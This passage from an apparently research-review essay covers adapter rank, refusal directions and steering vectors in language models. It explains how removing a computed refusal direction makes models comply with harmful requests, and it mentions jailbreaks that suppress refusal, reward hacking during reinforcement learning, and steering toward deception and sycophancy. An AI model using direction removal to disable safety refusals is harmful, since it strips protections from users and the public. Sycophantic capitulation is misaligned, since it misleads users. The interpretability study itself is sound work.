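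By the same argument, prior ability matters, because a grade carries a full bit only if the model is right about half the time. If the model is right 1% of the time, the grade carries 0.08 bits on average, and if it is never right, the grade carries none. Reinforcement learning of this kind can therefore make a model do something more often if it already does it sometimes, but it can't easily teach the model something it never does.

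### Thirteen numbers

Ordinary LoRA can't go below one rank per matrix. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a smaller kind of adapter called TinyLoRA:

$$M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u \qquad\qquad W' = W + U\Sigma M V^\top$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ contain the strongest singular directions of the original matrix, usually two, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$. Many of the model's weight matrices can share the same $v_i$, so an adapter for the whole model can have as few as one trainable value.

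Reinforcement learning with 13 trainable values raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 values, it reached 95%. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 values and 84% with 120. The 13 values take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, but task complexity would also count the code needed to rebuild the update from them.

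Much of that 15-point gain may come from learning to answer in a format the grader accepts. Morris and colleagues also trained the model on harder problems with a different prompt, and in that setup they report that the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training. That is 12 points higher than the untrained score in the first setup, and the difference can only come from how the model was prompted and how its answers were graded. Learning the format might therefore explain up to 12 of the 15 points. In the second setup, training 13 values raised the score by only 3.6 points.

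Harder tests give better evidence that the small adapter did something useful. MATH500 consists of 500 competition problems, and AIME 2024 has 30. The scores below are percentages from the second setup, and the first and last rows come from earlier work by other researchers:

| Values trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 |
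| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 |

On both of the harder tests, 13 values recovered about three quarters of the gain from full fine-tuning. The AIME figures are noisy, since one problem is worth 3.3 points, but the ten-point gain on MATH500 is less likely to be noise.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that training changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They don't think that 13 numbers contain much mathematics. If they are right, the result is a case of elicitation and rather like a change in disposition, because the model could already solve the extra problems and training made it more likely to do so.

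Differences between models support this reading. Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trainable values as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Larger models also needed fewer values than smaller ones. All of these experiments tested mathematics, so other skills might behave differently.

The smallest refusal adapter that Xue and Mirzasoleiman describe has more than 20,000 times as many values as the 13-value adapter for mathematics. But they were not looking for the smallest possible adapter, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether refusal or mathematics needs a larger one.

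### The training signal changes the rank

Supervised and reinforcement learning gave very different results when used to train the same 13 values on the same problems. Similar differences appear when researchers train every weight and then examine the update.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took models that had gone through full reinforcement learning and kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's update, enlarged to the size of the whole update. These reduced models had on average 99.17% of the reasoning accuracy of the fully trained ones. Updates from supervised training needed more directions. (The 99% is a ratio of final accuracies, so it includes whatever the models could do before training.)

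*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on one 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The median stable rank was 46 for supervised training on mathematics, 16 for reinforcement learning and 9 for on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but a teacher model gives feedback on every token.

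That last result complicates the explanation from Thinking Machines Lab. Feedback on every token provides far more information than one grade per answer, yet the stable rank was even lower. The important factor seems to be that the model trains on text it would write anyway, which requires smaller changes. Relative to the original weights, the distillation update was about 17 times smaller than the supervised one.

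When Yu and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% of directions in each update, again scaling them up to the update's original size, the distilled model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 39.4% to 41.5%. The supervised model's score fell from 38.3% to 1.7%, below the 29.2% that the model scored before either kind of training. This suggests that the supervised model's performance depended on the weaker directions, but some of the drop may come from scaling up the strong ones, since the supervised update was much larger to begin with.

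The stable rank of 46 for supervised mathematics training is within the range of 40 to 100 that Xue and Mirzasoleiman found for supervised refusal training. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but it provides no evidence that refusal training produces lower-rank updates than mathematics training when the training method is the same.

One experiment seems to show the reverse of the strong claim. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, kept only the strongest direction of the updates in five reasoning models. Earlier work had found that this preserves gains in mathematics. But SafetyBench scores fell by about four points in four of the models, and scores for following instructions also fell in four. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions maintain safety and other abilities outside mathematics.

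Scores on general knowledge, which is a capability, also fell by about three points in the four models whose safety scores fell, so this result doesn't show that skills need one direction and traits need many. The difference is between the skill that the training rewarded and everything else. Enlarging the strongest direction may also have done harm by itself. For example, one Qwen model scored 73.2% on SafetyBench after the procedure, lower than the 78.3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be the model it started from.

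*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that raising the LoRA rank past a threshold can also make performance collapse abruptly during reinforcement learning, as the model finds ways to earn rewards without coherent reasoning. The rank that works best in an experiment may therefore depend on training stability as well as on how much rank the task requires.

### Where adapters run out of room

Small adapters have limits. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reported that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but preserved more of what the model already knew. Thinking Machines Lab later found that the two perform equally well on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, provided the adapter covers the feed-forward blocks. On larger datasets, low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. This happened with both general instruction-following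 data and reasoning data.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much adapters can store by training them to memorize sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so every sequence contained 704 bits. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in predicting them had to come from memorization. On a small model, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable value, while full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Rank-1 adapters on two larger Qwen models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per value and were still improving when training ended.

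Capacity depended on an adapter's placement and rank as well as its number of values. In the small model, adapters on the feed-forward blocks stored 1.5 times as much as similarly sized adapters on the attention blocks. Rank-16 adapters on the same model stored 3.4 bits per value, while rank-1 adapters stored 2.4.

Pre-training did not help adapters memorize arbitrary data. Tan and colleagues attached adapters to a frozen network with random weights, and when training could also adjust the scale of the network's outputs, the adapters stored slightly more than they did on a pre-trained network. This kind of memorization therefore requires capacity in the adapter but no prior ability in the network. If 13 values could store two to four bits each, they would hold about one ten-digit phone number, but an adapter with that many values raised a model's MATH500 score by ten points.

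The training signal affects how much of an adapter's capacity a task uses. Tan and colleagues taught one small model three-digit addition with supervised training and with reinforcement learning, and reached about the same accuracy. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57. The researchers also hid random codes in the training data of a different task. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code and so was rarely rewarded for one.

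Learning new facts is a clear case of acquisition, and a rank-1 adapter can hold a surprising number of them. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained a rank-1 adapter on questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had never answered correctly. It learned essentially all of 500 new facts, and 98% of 3,000. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell as the number of new facts grew. If rank 1 is enough for 3,000 unrelated facts, a rank-1 adapter that carries refusal doesn't show that refusal is simple.

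In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) used adapters of ranks 2 to 1,024 to teach two models invented phone numbers and false statements that contradicted what the models knew. At every rank, accuracy fell as the material grew from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, and it fell earliest at low ranks. But 20,000 tokens contain at most about 340,000 bits, which should fit in a rank-2 adapter at the rates that Tan and colleagues measured. How much an adapter can hold in practice probably depends on how well training can store and retrieve facts, as well as on the adapter's size.

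### Traits that larger adapters failed to instil

*Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* describes traits that were hard to train even with far more trainable parameters than a rank-1 adapter has. The project aimed to make small models check their work, admit uncertainty and respond to feedback by training them on 1,085 examples written by larger models. The training seemed to work at first, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model gaining 15.3 points on a coding test and 33.9 points on a measure of how well it handled uncertainty.

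Neither gain was real. The coding test had cut off answers after 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the trained model scored 28.0%, compared with 36.0% for the original. With the same judging procedure for both models, the gain in handling uncertainty became a slight loss. The trained model had picked up phrases such as "let me reconsider", but when told its answer was wrong, it found the right one only 7.5% of the time, down from 10.5% before training.

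Performance also dropped in models with larger adapters. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's coding score fell from 83.5% to 62.8% with a rank-32 adapter. A version of Gemma with a rank-64 adapter included 37.9% of the required facts in its answers about French cooking, down from 45.2%, even though the training examples contained correct information.

The models may have been unable to find their own mistakes, but the training data may also explain the results. In the coding experiments, 89% of the example responses were essays instead of code, and imitating essays could easily make a model worse at programming. The experiments can't separate these explanations. They also did not include reinforcement learning, where a model would earn rewards for fixing its answers.

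Mathematics improved with 13 trainable values, while self-checking did not improve with a rank-64 adapter. The mathematics model was larger, could already solve many of the problems, and trained on its own answers, which explains this gap better than the idea that the trait needs more dimensions than the skill. The models in the refusal experiments could also already write refusals. Prior ability and the training signal explain much of the difference in how large an adapter has to be, leaving little in these experiments to be explained by the distinction between traits and skills. To isolate the effect of that distinction, researchers would have to train refusal and mathematics in the same model, with the same kind of feedback, and shrink both adapters until each one fails.

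## Is refusal controlled by one direction?

Steering can act on a single direction in the residual stream, so it tests the weak claim about traits more strictly than a rank-1 adapter does. Refusal is the best-studied case.

### How researchers find a refusal direction

The usual method compares two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. The researcher records the model's activations $h(p)$ for each prompt $p$, at one layer and usually just before the answer begins. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

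$$v = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harm}}} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{safe}}} h(p)$$

This difference reflects anything that separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones on average, including their subject, their wording, how dangerous they are, and whether the model is about to refuse.

Researchers then add the direction while the model processes harmless requests, to test whether it refuses them, and remove the direction while the model processes harmful ones, to test whether it complies. A direction can pass only the first test. For example, a vector that disrupts the model's computation might make it decline harmless requests, but removing that vector would not affect how it responds to harmful ones.

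*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that in each of 13 open chat models, of up to 72 billion parameters, a direction passed both tests. The paper presents this as an existence proof, so each model has at least one such direction but may have others. It also leaves open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger".

### Cones of refusal directions

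Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization. They started from a random vector and adjusted it so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

The optimized directions controlled refusal about as well as the averaged ones or better, and had fewer side effects. Removing the averaged direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimized direction lowered it only to 56.7. The averaged direction apparently includes something unnecessary for refusal.

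Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They described each region as a cone built from $N$ vectors $b_i$ at right angles to one another:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The coefficients $\lambda_i$ can't be negative, because subtracting a refusal direction would work against refusal. The researchers tested 256 random directions from each cone and found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tried. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and this happened faster in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions leveled off at four.

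If every direction in a five-dimensional cone controls refusal by itself, the steering dimensionality of refusal is still one, because steering dimensionality is the smallest number of directions a researcher needs to control it. The cone's dimension counts how many perpendicular directions each work alone.

Suppose a model adds up its activations along five directions and refuses when the total passes a threshold. Raising the activation along any one direction, or any mixture of them, far enough causes refusal. The five directions therefore form a cone, although the decision depends on a single total. If all five contribute equally, removing one takes away a fifth of the total, which prevents refusal only when the total was close to the threshold. With more directions, removing one would matter less. This would explain why larger cones contain weaker directions, and why the vectors at the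 edges of the cones tended to fail first.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a more general version of this argument. For small changes, adding $\alpha v$ to the activations changes the output by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive the output is to each activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, so infinitely many vectors can produce the same behavior. In experiments on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, adding random perpendicular vectors made little difference. But two sentiment vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions also gave similar results, which suggests that some of the steering may have had little effect to begin with.

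Optimization can also find directions that affect the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes directions that combine a part that varies between inputs but doesn't affect the output with a dormant part that could affect the output but normally stays constant. Intervening on the combined direction activates the dormant part. In an example that *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits, such an intervention reduced the gap between two answers' scores by 46.7%, though replacing the block's entire output changed the gap by only 8%. The 2023 paper suggests that these misleading directions are less likely in the residual stream, where refusal directions lie.

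Wollschläger and colleagues have better evidence that refusal involves several mechanisms. They found that removing one direction could weaken a perpendicular one in later layers, so perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. They then searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the others at any layer. Several of these still controlled refusal, although each new one was weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew steadily as they removed more of these directions together, and removing four or more worked better than removing the averaged direction.

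Refusal therefore seems to have several separate contributors, but they could all feed into one decision, like the five numbers in the example. The search may also have favored directions that feed into the same decision, because the researchers trained every direction toward the same target responses, which they had generated by steering with the averaged direction.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

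Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. These kinds included refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing information, of requests for things the model can't do, and of questions that treat the model as a person.

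In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and crime, but only 0.13 between those for general safety and incomplete requests. Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind had average similarities above 0.95.

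Steering with these different directions had similar effects. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, half of which the model should refuse and half of which it should answer. Under strong steering, all eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% of those it should answer. This similarity is partly inevitable, because a model that refuses nearly every prompt will behave much the same whichever direction caused the refusals.

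Weaker steering gives a better comparison. At one moderate strength, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 66% of the harmless prompts, and the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it refuse 38%. Doubling the strength of the second direction raised its rate to 66% too. With the rates matched, the two directions made Gemma refuse 98% and 100% of the prompts it should refuse. So the directions need different strengths, but they give about the same trade-off between refusing those prompts and refusing harmless ones.

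One exception is Qwen-7B-Chat, where steering with the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed the refusal rate. In Gemma, over-refusal was only 20 to 29% under the weakest steering, even though the researchers chose the test prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of the harmless ones. The comparisons between directions are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

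The directions also affected how the models refused. The direction for questions about the model as a person made Gemma explain that it was an AI without feelings, while the one for incomplete requests made it say that it didn't understand. To check whether subject matter alone explained this, Joad and colleagues rewrote the safety prompts to keep their topics but invite refusals based on the model's limitations. With a direction computed from the rewritten prompts, the number of such refusals rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Other rewrites had smaller effects or none, and the refusal styles were less distinct in the other two models.

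Removing the directions gave less uniform results. In Gemma, removing the best direction computed from a single kind of refusal stopped 14% of refusals across all kinds, and the others stopped 4% or fewer. In the main results, removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds stopped 70 to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. But the detailed results show that these figures came from the best of several ways of choosing prompts, and that simple mixtures averaged only 27 to 46%. The different kinds of refusal seem to share a component, but how many refusals stop when a direction is removed depends heavily on the prompts used to compute it.

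The shared component doesn't account for all refusals. Removing one direction derived from safety refusals left Gemma still refusing 34 to 45% of requests in the four categories unrelated to safety or over-refusal, compared with at most 15% in the other seven.

Joad and colleagues also decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each of eleven kinds of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features most associated with it, out of 16,384. Almost 900 appeared on all eleven lists. Lists this long may include many features that barely distinguish refusals from other responses, so the overlap could exaggerate how much the kinds have in common.

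Mistaken refusals may not depend on the same direction as correct ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as translating or decoding text that sounds dangerous. Removing the refusal direction for harmful requests cut correct refusals from 68% to 20%, but reduced mistaken refusals less. The directions for the two types of refusal had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 at one layer, and the direction for mistaken refusals varied by task.

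Maskey and colleagues also needed more principal components to cover 80% of the variance in activations for mistaken refusals. This may partly reflect differences between the tasks, so it doesn't show that steering over-refusal requires that many directions.

### How many directions a researcher needs

Wang and colleagues measured steering dimensionality directly by testing 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find the number at which control levels off. They extracted the directions from 200 contrasting pairs of texts using three standard methods: K-means clustering, principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition. K-means with one cluster is the same as averaging the differences within the pairs.

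To test addition, they used 50 harmless questions. To test removal, they used four sets of 50 prompts:

- harmful requests;
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse anything harmful;
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything;
- harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything.

One direction was enough to control safety refusals in both models, and more directions added little. In Qwen, removing three or more began to make the responses incoherent. All three extraction methods worked on Qwen, but PCA did not control refusals effectively on Llama. This may be because PCA subtracts the average difference, which the usual method relies on, before looking for directions.

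Five directions were not enough to control refusal in general. Removing them was ineffective on all four sets of prompts in Llama, and in Qwen it affected refusals but also damaged coherence. Removing the direction for safety refusals also did little to stop refusals that the model had been instructed to make.

Wang and colleagues built the two contrasts from different material, so this result may not show that instructed refusal has a higher dimension. For safety refusals, they compared harmful prompts with harmless ones and took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answered. For general refusal, they paired each harmless question with a refusal and with a helpful answer, and took the activations at the end of the answer. By then the model has already refused or complied, so the activations may reflect that the text is a refusal without causing refusal. These texts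 also left out the instruction to refuse, which triggers most of the refusals in the test.

The Llama results suggest that this mismatch matters. The five directions taken from responses failed even on ordinary harmful requests, which a single direction taken from prompts can control. The single direction's success puts an upper limit on the steering dimensionality of ordinary refusal. The five directions' failure on instructed refusals doesn't show that instructed refusal needs more than five, because five others might control it.

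A fairer test would derive both kinds of direction from prompts. For instructed refusal, researchers could compare the same harmless question after an instruction to refuse everything and after an instruction to answer everything. Even then, an intervention that stopped the refusals would make the model disobey an explicit instruction, so it might interfere with instruction following in general.

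### What leads to refusal

Recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps. *Minionese* (2026) cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. Harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal grew through the later ones. The harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer (cosine similarity of at most 0.10). This could explain why a model can recognize harm in several languages but refuse less consistently in some of them.

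*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested which information affects refusal in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. For each of 42 matched pairs of requests, the experiment copied part of the activations from one request to the other, first along a single direction and then across a larger share of a three-dimensional subspace for moral content. Copying a larger share had more effect on the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal leveled off at what a single harm direction achieved. About three quarters of the influence on refusal came from outside the moral subspace. In Llama, refusal depended on broader moral content, so the result may not hold across models.

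Most of OLMo-3's moral subspace formed during pre-training, but its refusal direction did not. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the base model. Post-training may therefore mainly connect an existing ability to recognize harm to a new response, refusal, which would help explain why a rank-1 adapter can train it.

Reblitz-Richardson also measured the participation ratio, an estimate of the number of effective dimensions, at the last token before the answer and found values between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models. So refusal has one control direction even though the activations at that token have more effective dimensions. These values describe all the activity at that token, not just refusal. A model's answer to an arithmetic question might also pass through a stage with equally few dimensions.

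One direction therefore controls safety refusals in the sense that a researcher can turn them on and off with one vector. This doesn't mean that the vector is unique or that refusal has a single cause. The best interpretation of the evidence is that several kinds of refusal share a variable that controls whether the model refuses. Different considerations can raise this variable, and it doesn't fully determine the style of refusal. Refusals unrelated to safety also depend on something else, and nobody yet knows how many directions are needed to control them.

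## Steering other traits: where one direction works and where it fails

Refusal responds unusually well to a single vector. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried the same approach on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. These included personality traits such as extraversion, bad behaviors such as deception, formatting habits, and impersonations of stock characters such as a pirate and public figures such as Marie Curie.

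For each behavior, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. The average difference in activations at layer 15 gave the steering vector. They then compared adding the vector with simply telling the model to play the part. An AI judge scored how strongly the answers showed each behavior, from 0 to 100:

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
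|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment (deception, sycophancy and similar) | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust dispositions but can't supply knowledge. A trait such as neuroticism affects how the model says everything, so adding a constant vector is enough. Imitating Marie Curie requires particular facts, and they think the vector doesn't activate those facts. If they are right, this is some of the most direct support for the strong claim that traits need fewer dimensions than skills.

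The results are less clear than that because steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the question, while prompted answers scored around 88 and 80. These averages cover all 50 behaviors, so the personality answers may have been better, but many of the steered answers would probably fail a test that counts only coherent responses. Incoherence might even raise some of the trait scores. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, and answers that stray from the question are likely to contain made-up claims.

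The comparison with prompting also exaggerates the difference between the categories. Under steering, stock characters scored only four points lower than misalignment. Steering looks like a failure for stock characters because prompting works so well for them, whereas post-training probably makes models resist instructions to deceive or manipulate. The ranking changed when Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, with stock characters and formatting habits reaching higher peak scores than personality and misalignment.

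The experiment also does not test a skill such as arithmetic. Imitating a public figure requires both style and facts, and the model already contains the facts, since prompting alone scored 89.1. The low score for steering therefore shows that one vector at one layer did not elicit this knowledge well. Bas and Novak acknowledge that another layer might have worked better.

### Facts respond at later layers

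Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that how well steering works for facts depends heavily on the layer. Billa applies the unembedding, which turns the last layer's activations into predictions, to earlier layers. Billa defines a concept's linear accessibility at a layer as the share of prompts for which this gives the correct next word.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, linear accessibility for arithmetic, geography and three other kinds of question was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. A small nonlinear probe could recover more than 70% of the answers at layer 15, so the model already had much of the information by then. But steering had no effect until the answers became linearly accessible. When Billa added a vector from "London" toward "Paris" at layer 22, the model placed Big Ben in Paris, but adding it at layer 13 did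 nothing.

Refusal was already easy to steer at the middle layer of a small Llama model, so testing only a middle layer, as Bas and Novak did, could make dispositions look easier to steer than knowledge. A Marie Curie vector might not work at later layers, though, because imitating her takes many words and Billa's tests needed only one.

Linear accessibility also predicted which concepts could be steered. Across 24 simple concepts, its highest value at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. In Llama 8B, accessibility for continents peaked at 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, accessibility peaked below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. Part of the correlation comes from concepts with no accessibility, which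 steering hardly affected. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the five models but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the others.

So one direction can change a factual answer, much as one direction can change whether a model refuses. But the arithmetic vector pushed the model toward answering "9" on problems with other correct answers, which usually made the model wrong. The vector controlled the output without computing the answer. These results weaken the idea that knowledge can't be steered, but they provide little evidence about how many dimensions a skill needs.

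Single-word predictors are also of limited use for dispositions. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that sycophancy and hallucination don't correspond to any one token, so there is no correct next word to look for.

### When steering backfires

In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported that some behaviors could not be steered at any layer or strength, and that a steering vector could push a model away from the intended behavior. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues investigated why in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each covering one behavior, such as a political attitude or a willingness to be shut down. They measured how far steering moved the model's preference toward the answer that showed the behavior.

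On average, steering made the desired answer more likely, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions. That share was 3% in some datasets and 50% in others.

Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behavior could be almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they performed about equally well on average. As with refusal, a behavior did not have a unique direction.

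The activations were a better predictor of how well steering worked. Each steering vector was an average of difference vectors, one from each pair of training examples. When these difference vectors pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and backfired less often. Steering also worked better when activations with and without the behavior overlapped less along the steering vector.

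In a longer follow-up, Braun found that the most steerable behaviors needed fewer examples to produce a stable vector. But adding instructions to the training prompts made the differences agree much more without clearly improving steering, so some of that agreement may reflect the instructions' repeated wording. Vectors from different kinds of prompt tended to succeed on the same datasets, but often not on the same questions. When steering has the reverse effect on a particular question, the cause may therefore be the vector more than the behavior.

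Braun concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for some behaviors. These behaviors may involve several directions, but scattered differences could also come from noise around a single direction that the average fails to recover.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, provide some evidence about these explanations. They extended the tests to six models and 38 datasets, and compared steering success with a signal-to-noise ratio:

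$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the steering vector, and the denominator is the sum of the variance within the examples that show the behavior and the variance within those that don't. The ratio is high when the two groups are far apart relative to their spread. Across all the models, the ratio correlated with steering success at 0.76.

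They also estimated how many dimensions the difference vectors occupy. They call this number intrinsic dimension, but it describes a set of activations and is unrelated to trainable weights. Steering success correlated weakly and positively with it, between 0.16 and 0.39 depending on the model, and the correlation nearly vanished after they controlled for the layer. If behaviors resisted steering because they involve many dimensions, the correlation should have been negative, so this result is evidence against the simplest version of the high-dimensional explanation. However, the difference vectors include variation unrelated to the behavior, so the estimate may not measure the behavior's own dimension.

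Bhattarai and Alhanai then built artificial activations with one known behavioral direction and added other features as noise. The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how well the average difference recovered the true direction. Steering may therefore fail because the researcher has a poor estimate of a direction that does exist. The simulation can't show that every real behavior has such a direction, since they built one into the data.

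Bas and Novak found no relation between steering success and the separation between their positive and negative examples (the correlation was −0.045). This may not conflict with the result above, because they appear to have measured the separation without dividing by the spread, and they scored open-ended answers instead of preferences between two options.

A steering vector may also contain components that push behavior away from the intended effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) identifies the directions in which changing a vector affects behavior most sharply. Keeping only the part of the vector along those directions reversed the intended effect in all 36 conditions tested, across three models. A correction based on this finding outperformed the ordinary vector in all 25 tests of open-ended writing. So at least some of the unreliability of steering comes from the vector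 itself, and a better vector can reduce it.

### Traits that have nowhere to go

Steering can also appear to fail because the model already shows the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering produced the largest gains in traits the models rarely showed by default, including exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy.

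This pattern arises partly because the scale stops at 100, so a trait that starts at 95 can gain only five points. A small gain therefore doesn't mean that the trait has no direction or that it has many. Lowering the trait would be a better test.

The same trait can also be easy to steer in one model and not in another. Of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b. For "evil", the usual method failed in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples needed to compute a vector. A usable direction did exist, since a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model worked in the original.

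Some traits that steer well are shallower than the word "disposition" suggests. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports tests of 36 vectors. The traits that steered most reliably were those that affect the structure and style of a whole response, while unusual styles and styles that appear only in particular places were the hardest to steer. Even successful vectors lost much of their effect when applied to summaries and emails, and combining up to four vectors weakened the traits and made the text less coherent. These results suggest that adding a constant vector works well for traits that suit every part of a response, such as a cheerful tone, but not for habits that should appear only occasionally.

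### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a hard case because it takes many forms. Models may praise bad work, endorse a user's politics or abandon a correct answer when the user objects. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studies the last of these, which it calls capitulation, in eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

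They asked each model trivia questions, then pushed back in one of four ways, such as expressing doubt or citing an expert. For questions where a model sometimes gave in and sometimes didn't, they averaged the difference between its activations in the two cases to get a direction. They then tested how well this direction predicted giving in on questions that weren't used to compute it. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen case of giving in lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen case of standing firm, so guessing would score 0.5. Before collecting data, they decided that a usable direction had to score at least 0.70.

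Qwen 7B (0.778), Qwen 14B (0.720) and Llama 8B (0.710) reached that level, but none of the five models below 7 billion parameters did. A direction for whether the user had pushed back at all scored a perfect 1.0 in every model, so the method could find a clear direction when there was one. Even the better scores may partly reflect the type of pushback, because the cases compared for each question always involved different types.

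Removing the direction at every layer of Qwen 7B reduced the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers from 17.8% to 13.0%. That is a drop of about a quarter, whereas removing a refusal direction can stop most refusals. In Llama 8B, removal had no detectable effect, although 13% of its responses in this test got stuck in repetition whether or not the direction was removed. Aamir and Bin Adil did not run the test on Qwen 14B.

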